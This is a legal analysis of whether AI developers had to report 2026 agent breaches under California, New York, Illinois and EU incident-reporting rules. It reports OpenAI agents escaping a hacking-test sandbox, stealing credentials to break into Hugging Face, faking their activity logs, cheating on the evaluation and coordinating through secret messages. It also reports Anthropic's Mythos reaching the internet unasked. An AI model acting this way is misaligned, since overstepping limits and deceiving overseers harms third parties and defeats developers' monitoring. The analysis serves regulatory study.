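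Anthropic reported that its models took application and infrastructure credentials from one company. It said they also took credentials from a second company's security scanner and used them to get further into that company's systems. The victim may have had to give notice about the personal information mentioned in Anthropic's registration statement, depending on what the information was and where the person lived. The stolen credentials were less likely to require notice, although they gave the models much more power.

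Breach laws cover some credentials but not others. Under the GDPR, a login that belongs to an identifiable person is personal data, but a key that one server uses to talk to another generally isn't. California's law covers a username combined with its password. Its definition doesn't include an access token, a string of characters that software uses in place of a password, even though a token can open the same account. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which it called a precaution.

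If the agent in the California example had taken only an access token for the records system, the hospital would probably have owed none of the notices in the table, even though anyone who found the token in the developer's logs could have used it to open all 600 records. Contracts can fill part of this gap. Thompson Coburn's *When an AI Agent Broke Out of Its Test* (2026) lists contractual notification duties and data-breach laws among the ways most organisations could face immediate legal exposure. A hosting agreement, for example, can require notice of any unauthorised access, whatever the intruder took. But a developer rarely has a contract with an organisation that its agent enters by accident.

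## Checking the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents, even if the developer has never dealt with the victim. Only California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was in force when the 2026 breaches happened. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require developers to report a *critical safety incident* and define the term in the same way. The definition is so narrow that California officials think the Hugging Face breach fell outside it, though evidence published later makes that less certain.

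### Who reports, and to whom

The laws apply to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes later fine-tuning. Unreleased models count too, so an internal research prototype like OpenAI's is covered if its training passed that threshold. A lab that only tests other companies' models is not a frontier developer, but frontier developers must report incidents "pertaining to" their models, including those that happen during a contractor's test.

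A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for smaller developers that fail to do so.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
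| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
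| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The New York column follows the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which differs a great deal from the bill that the legislature passed in 2025. The original trigger was a "safety incident", which, according to Mondaq, included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted that description quite well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the trigger with California's. New York's act applies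 only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a prototype run solely in Texas.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has no such limit on its reporting duty. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion a week later.

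A report under any of these laws can be very short. The developer must give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to name the victim or explain which safeguards failed. The reports are exempt from public records laws. The states may share them with other parts of government, but none of the laws requires anyone to tell the victim.

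### The four categories

An event is a critical safety incident if it falls into any one of four categories:

| Category | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
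| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to harm on the scale in the table, in a single incident, by doing one of three things. The model might give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

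The thresholds produce odd results for developer-caused breaches. If an escaped agent changes a hospital's medication records and one patient falls ill, the developer has to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. But if the agent wipes the records of a thousand companies and causes $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, the first three categories don't apply. A fall in the companies' share prices wouldn't count toward the $1 billion threshold, because the laws exclude losses in equity value.

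California's legislature chose these thresholds deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. These included limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The fourth category still doesn't require harm, so it is the only one that could have covered the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt.

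### Did OpenAI's agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth category requires a frontier model to use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents arguably deceived Hugging Face when they logged in with other people's credentials, but deceiving the victim doesn't count. Under this category, a developer may therefore have to report an agent that hides its actions from the developer's staff but stays inside the developer's systems, yet not have to report one that escapes through a misconfigured firewall and breaks into a hospital's network.

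In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), the lawyers Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met this part of the test, since they had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its evaluation with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena also offered a more innocent explanation, that the agents were simply using every available means to solve the task. No public information at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

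On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and METR published an independent investigation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes their findings. Agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

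The faked logs are much stronger evidence than the messages. The messages may have been secret in that nobody had planned for them, but one of OpenAI's teams had noticed the board in May. A false log entry misleads whoever relies on the log. But if the agents wrote the false entries to fool the software that scored the test, OpenAI could say that they were cheating on the test, not trying to undermine its monitoring. That distinction would be slight if the security team also relied on those logs to learn what the agents had done.

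OpenAI could also argue that deception requires intent to deceive, and that nobody can show what a model intends. The laws don't define "deceptive techniques", but the phrase describes what a model does, and a regulator can establish from the records whether an entry was false and whether it concealed a breach of the rules. On the evidence now available, OpenAI's agents probably met this part of the test.

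Other breaches probably didn't fall into this category. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence of its models trying to evade oversight, and if that is right, none of its four incidents qualifies. The laws refer to the frontier developer's controls and monitoring, but when a contractor runs the test, as an outside lab did with Google's Gemini, the agent may deceive only the contractor. A developer could therefore avoid this category by having someone else run its riskiest tests.

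### Was the evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior"?

The fourth category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers sometimes give a model a motive and an opportunity to switch off its own monitoring, to see whether it will. If developers had to report every such test to the state, they might run fewer.

California's law excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills, and had put them in a sandbox to contain them. Arnold and Llerena likewise conclude that the evaluation was arguably not designed to elicit the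 behaviour that followed.

An April test described by KQED is harder to classify. A researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message from outside. The model did so, then found a way to the wider internet without being asked. If the model had deceived Anthropic only in that later stage, the exclusion probably wouldn't cover the deception, though a developer could fairly argue that the whole exercise was a test of escaping.

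### Did the breach demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk"?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part of the test to satisfy. They point out that almost every improvement in a model's abilities makes it slightly more dangerous, and that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The best argument on the other side rests on the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, and only the scale of the harm fell short. But the fourth category concerns risk, so a small loss doesn't settle whether it applies. A hostile intruder with the agents' administrator-level access to Hugging Face might have tampered with files that thousands of companies download. NotPetya, a 2017 attack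 of this type, spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and did about $10 billion in damage, according to US officials.

The later disclosures strengthen this argument. Hundreds of agents had worked together without anyone telling them to, and agents got back onto the internet within days of OpenAI rebuilding the server they had used. Fortune (2026) reported in August that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in the company's own safety rules, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. OpenAI paused some internal work on it. The Astra finding makes a larger attack harder to dismiss as far-fetched, but it doesn't prove anything about what the July breach demonstrated, because a different model broke into Hugging Face.

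None of the laws defines the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. One sensible baseline would be the developer's own latest assessment. Large developers in California must already send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Under this baseline, an incident demonstrates a material increase if it would lead a careful assessor to raise the previous estimate substantially. A breach that led OpenAI to rethink how it isolates and monitors its agents would probably qualify. But a court could just as easily compare the model with others of its generation and find nothing unusual.

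Two parts of SB 53 suggest that a court should favour reporting. The act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. The legislature's decision to narrow the bill favours OpenAI, although a court might also infer that lawmakers wanted to hear about some incidents early, because they left one category without a harm requirement. The case for reporting is reasonable and, on the facts published in August, slightly stronger than the case against it, though it was much weaker in July.

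### What California has done so far

At a state Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but it doesn't explain which part of the test the breach failed. Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

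Cal OES's view isn't final. Only the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for a fine, and he has announced an investigation into the breach. A court would probably give the agency's view some weight without being bound by it.

No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report under SB 53, but the reports are confidential, so some may have been filed. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary will be anonymized. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

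Developers have little official guidance on how to comply. Cal OES's web page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a reporting portal and repeats some of the legislature's findings, but doesn't explain what counts as deception or a material increase in risk. Anyone can use the portal, including the victim of a breach, but the agency is required to review only developers' reports.

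A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York has more flexibility because its new office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

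OpenAI said in August that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The law's trigger had not changed by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta still described the definition as narrow. Any new bill must wait for the legislative session that opens on 7 December. In September, the main sponsors of the three state laws urged the leading companies to agree on a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*).

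### What counts as discovery

California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. It could mean learning the facts, or realising that they amount to a critical safety incident. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by starting its 72 hours when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by waiting for its lawyers to decide whether the facts qualify.

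New York's act starts the reporting clock at the developer's determination "or" reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo in which Hochul announced her agreement with the legislature. The memo mentions only a determination, and the final text adds reasonable belief. The safe reading is that the earlier date applies, because the added words would achieve nothing if a developer could choose the later one.

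Suppose that at 10:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers find that an agent has falsified its logs and escaped from a test, and that these facts are enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The company's lawyers do not conclude that one has occurred until 10:00 on Wednesday 10 March.

| State | Deadline counted from the facts | Deadline counted from the lawyers' conclusion |
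|---|---|---|
| California | 16 March | 25 March |
| New York | 10:00 on 4 March | 10:00 on 13 March, if the company may choose |
| Illinois | 10:00 on 4 March | Not available |

In the Hugging Face case, the date of discovery depends on when OpenAI knew about the deception. Learning on 20 July that its agents had broken into another company would not by itself have counted as discovery. If OpenAI first learned of the faked logs from METR's report on 26 August, a report to Cal OES would have been due by 10 September. If its own staff had found the faked logs earlier, the report would have been due earlier.

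The 24-hour deadline is simpler but rarely applies. The event must already be a critical safety incident, and the developer must discover that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If a developer's agent is running uncontrolled in a hospital's network, the developer should call the hospital and the police at once. But none of these laws requires that call if the agent hasn't deceived anyone at the developer and no one has been hurt yet.

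### Duties that don't depend on the definition

SB 53 can still apply to a developer that decides it has no critical safety incident to report. A large developer that reassesses the risk of its internal models after a breach must send Cal OES a summary of the new assessment. Developers also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would include playing down what a breach revealed, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

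The developer also has to follow its own published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework promises to tell the authorities about any serious loss of control, breaking that promise can cost the company up to $1 million, even if the statute does not require the report. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report the company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law.

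New York and Illinois have similar rules on summaries, misleading statements and frameworks, although Illinois won't require a framework until 2028.

### How high the threshold should be

One argument for a high threshold is that an agency with a small staff can read a few important reports carefully, but might miss the one that matters among hundreds of minor ones. Companies also benefit from knowing what they must report, and deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses are fairly easy to recognise. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation without freezing a valuable technology. Newsom was also willing to sign a modest law, whereas in 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Wiener now believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

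Over-reporting is less of a concern here than under CIRCIA because few companies train frontier models. But each of them runs a huge number of tests, and Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Some threshold of seriousness is necessary, because if every deceptive act by a model were reportable, Cal OES could receive thousands of reports a week about agents cheating on tests.

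At the start, a developer seldom has the facts needed to apply this test. Arnold and Llerena object that it's often impossible to tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether an incident signals greater danger, without more information, which incident reports are supposed to produce. The developer must explain on the form why the event qualifies, so it has no obvious way to report something it only suspects. A company that looks less closely at its logs is also less likely to discover anything it has to report.

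The Hugging Face case supports them. The faked logs became public because OpenAI chose to let outside investigators in, and Mission Local reports that even they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. If OpenAI had refused, the logs, which are the most important fact in the legal analysis, might still be unknown. The case also weakens the argument from legal certainty. The three categories that require harm are reasonably clear, but months later lawyers are still arguing about whether the fourth applied, and it is the only one meant to catch a dangerous incident before anyone is hurt.

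SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while government gathers the information it needs for future policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The paper adds that California will need to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. If officials are right that the breach fell outside the law, SB 53 produced no report on the most instructive incident of its first year. A short, provisional notice based on suspicion would be a small burden on a developer, and it would serve the goal of informing policy better than a report that has to wait for proof.

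## Checking the EU AI Act's serious-incident duty

California officials think OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to the state. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful AI models under the EU's AI Act. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required that report, partly because they disagree about whether the breach caused the kind of harm that must be reported and whether the Act applies to a model its developer is still testing.

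### Why Article 55 matters and Article 73 usually doesn't

Two articles of the Act require companies to report a "serious incident". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. Their providers must report to national authorities, normally within 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for, so a general-purpose model that escapes from a hacking test would rarely qualify.

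The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The relevant duty for a developer-caused breach is in Article 55(1)(c), which requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far above the Act's threshold. A contractor doesn't become the provider of a model by testing it, so the duty stays with the developer when someone else runs the test.

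### Did the breach do the right kind of harm?

Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system malfunctions, or is otherwise involved, and this leads "directly or indirectly" to any one of four harms:

| Harm | Did the Hugging Face breach cause it? |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No, because Hugging Face recovered |
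| Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights | Arguable, because the agents used login credentials that belonged to users |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, unless stolen code and seized servers count as serious harm to property |

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has criticised. The third harm is the only one that doesn't have to be serious. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so a violation of the GDPR could be enough. If an agent copied a hospital's patient files and the developer then kept them unlawfully, this would probably be the easiest harm to establish. It is harder for Hugging Face. The users' logins may be personal data, but an intrusion doesn't by itself prove that either company broke the GDPR.

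The word "indirectly" in the definition of a serious incident could greatly widen the reporting duty. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical test and causes harm only after a doctor relies on the result. The same definition applies under Article 55, so a developer might have to report an incident in which its agent posted a hospital's passwords online, if a criminal later used them to shut down equipment and a patient died.

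Fischer and Presta report that the Commission also considers cybersecurity breaches to be serious incidents, but its guidelines on this aren't binding. They think the Act's own definition arguably doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and their doubt is fair based on the text alone. A serious breach will often cause one of the four harms in the definition, but the definition doesn't list the breach itself as one. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the Commission's reading is right.

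### The Code of Practice's deadlines

The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out its deadlines for an initial report:

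| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, so the developer can't wait for proof.

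The five-day deadline is the one that best fits breaches caused by a developer's own model. It shows that the Code's drafters expected reports of cyberattacks, although these aren't among the four harms listed in Article 3(49). Because the Code is voluntary, it can't add a fifth harm to the Act. A signatory that ignored the deadline would break its commitment and lose an easy way to show that it complies, but the Commission would still have to prove a violation of the Act before fining it.

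OpenAI connected the Hugging Face breach to its own agents on 20 July, so its initial report was due by 25 July under the five-day deadline. If the only relevant harm was an infringement of fundamental rights, OpenAI had until 4 August. After the initial report, a developer sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The initial report has to cover:

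- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and the victim or group affected;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved, and the evidence of its involvement;
- what the developer has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do.

The developer may leave gaps if it records what it doesn't yet know. The final report must add an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or that the model bypassed, and describe related patterns the developer has noticed, such as near misses. This is much more than California's "short and plain statement", and it includes most of what a form written for victims leaves out. According to act legal, the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

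Sending a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The developer must keep its records for at least five years. The Act doesn't require the developer to send the report or the records to the victim, even though the report names the victim.

### Does the Act apply to a test?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August analysis for the think tank CEP, Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty because OpenAI had not released the model and was running the evaluation internally. He adds that Article 55(1)(c) applies only to providers of models already on the market.

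But OpenAI was testing two models, and one of them was already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts only tests done before a model's release, so it can't exempt the tests of that model.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. (Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.) Fischer and Presta cite the article to support the opposite conclusion about the breach, although Bastians and Herbosch state under their title that it was reportable. Their view has a good basis in the Act's text because one of the models in the test had been released. If the next breach involves only unreleased models, a developer will have a much better argument for not reporting it.

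OpenAI could reply that its unreleased prototype was chiefly responsible for the breach. This might not help, because an indirect contribution from the released model would be enough. Küsters describes agents posting working exploits on the shared message board, where any other agent could use them. If agents running on the released model posted exploits that the prototype's agents then used against Hugging Face, both models were involved.

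The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but if a developer tests only an unreleased model and it accidentally escapes onto the internet, the escape doesn't meet the Act's definition of that phrase. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The Commission has a better argument from the wording of Article 55. The article places the duty on the provider and does not require the incident to involve a model the provider has released. OpenAI is already a provider because of the models it sells. The Act's preamble also refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model. The Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of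 a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

This reading makes sense for a model that the developer later releases, since risks can build up during training, but it is much less convincing for a prototype that the developer never means to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the duties may never apply to such a prototype.

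Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report in which an unnamed Commission official made a different argument. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has been put into service.

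Scannell is right about that. Under the Act, a company places a product on the market or puts it into service by supplying it, or by using it itself for its intended purpose. An agent's escape from a sandbox is neither supply nor intended use. The official could respond that Article 2(8) exempts only the *activity* of testing, and that breaking into another company isn't testing. That reading seems sensible, but even without the exemption, the duties in Article 55 depend on having a model on the market.

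So the Act probably applied to the Hugging Face test, because it involved a released model, but it probably wouldn't apply to the same escape by an unreleased model alone. That is a serious gap because, as Küsters points out, developers run their most demanding tests before release. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. He wants the Commission to create a way to report incidents in pre-release tests, perhaps through the Code or guidance on Article 55. That could work for companies that have signed the Code, but if Article 2(8) exempts a company's tests, neither would bind it unless it had signed.

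### What the AI Office has asked for

Officials told Foo that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their incidents before going public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 31 July). OpenAI went public on 21 July, so its briefing came no more than a day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face. That was well within five days, if a briefing counts as an initial report. The officials expected both companies to send more information.

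OpenAI's report to the AI Office isn't public. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report, on 14 October, that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny, the Office sent them formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough.

The Commission hasn't said what was missing, but the subjects of its requests give some idea. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that they are external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, particularly whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These subjects concern how a company normally contains its models, while an incident report mostly explains what happened. So the Office may have wanted more about OpenAI's safeguards, without necessarily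 finding fault with its account of the breach.

The requests may not have been only about the breaches, either. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name OpenAI or Anthropic. On 9 September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) had already described requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

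All this can fairly be called an "investigation" if the word isn't taken to mean a formal case. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens the proceedings that can end in a fine. The October reports don't mention any such proceedings or any finding that either company violated the AI Act. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, don't mention an outcome.

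According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that the panel's members warned many incidents may go unreported.

### Powers and fines since August

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and order a developer to let it evaluate a model. Under the European Commission's implementing act, an evaluation can include access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

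If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are less useful against a prototype because it was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems.

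Despite these powers, the EU regime does not require an independent external investigation after an incident, as GovAI notes. The Office also has limited capacity to investigate incidents itself, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The 7% maximum that press reports sometimes mention is for violating the Act's outright prohibitions.

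The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures. This power may matter more than the reporting duty. A developer that considers its tests exempt can reasonably decline to file a report, but it takes a much bigger risk by answering a formal request carelessly.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it ends. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, before the power to fine took effect on 2 August, and OpenAI would surely object to a fine for anything it did before then. The Commission would have an easier case against a developer that still hadn't sent a required report after that date.

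### Which other breaches reached the AI Office?

| Incident in 2026 | Did the developer send a formal report? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Yes, according to a Commission spokesperson, but the date is unknown |
| OpenAI's agents use the software registry RubyGems | No, as of 18 September |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | Anthropic briefed the Commission, but it isn't clear whether it filed a formal report |
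| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | Not publicly known |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Not publicly known |

Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had occupied the wiki, a dormant German-language site, for about two months in the spring and written some 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web cites a Reuters report in which Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Regnier's confirmation is the better evidence because he spoke on the record for the authority that received the report.

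OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki incident. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. Posting there may not have been unauthorised access, because people edited the site communally. The Next Web notes that misbehaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious deadline under the Code. If the duty did apply, whether OpenAI met it depends on the filing date, which Regnier withheld.

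The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the RubyGems incident led the registry to delete over 500 malicious files in May and accept no new sign-ups for four days. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit vulnerabilities. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

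Soares says the Act required that report, but the published facts don't establish that. Nobody was hurt and the disruption was reversible, so the RubyGems incident would have to qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Act's definition may not include those. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The company also seems to have sorted its incidents by type. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that it handled the Hugging Face incident as a conventional security incident and the wiki incident as misalignment, its term for a model behaving in ways nobody intended. The Act doesn't make that distinction, so a developer has to report the incident if a misaligned agent causes one of the four harms.

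Even if neither the wiki nor RubyGems needed its own report, both may belong in the final report on Hugging Face, which must describe near misses that OpenAI can reasonably assume are connected to the breach. OpenAI could say it has no evidence of a connection, as it does about its agents' other activity in May. But in all three cases, which happened within about three months, its agents used somebody else's website in ways nobody had planned, and a regulator looking for a root cause would want to know that.

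## Working out the deadlines when the cause is not yet known

Most of these laws allow between 24 hours and 15 days for a first report. In the Hugging Face case, the date from which a deadline runs matters more than its length. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it worked out that its agents were responsible, and told the public on 21 July. If the deadlines ran from 20 July, OpenAI could have met even a 24-hour one. But if they ran from 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its servers, all but the longest had passed before OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was involved.

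### What starts each clock

An organisation's staff usually see an alert, suspect an intrusion, confirm it, and only later work out how much damage it did. Reporting deadlines start at different points in this process. The US defence contractor rule can apply very early because, as JD Supra points out, it covers activities that "may have" occurred. Under CIRCIA's proposed rule, the deadline starts when the organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The SEC's deadline of four business days starts only when a company decides that an incident is material, which can take weeks.

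CISA warns that a rule allowing 24 hours from *confirmation* of an incident could allow much more time than its own 72 hours from reasonable belief. Suppose a company reasonably believes at 09:00 on a Monday that someone has broken in. Its CIRCIA report is due by 09:00 that Thursday. If the company confirms the break-in at 09:00 the following Monday, a report due 24 hours after confirmation would not be due until Tuesday, five days after the CIRCIA deadline.

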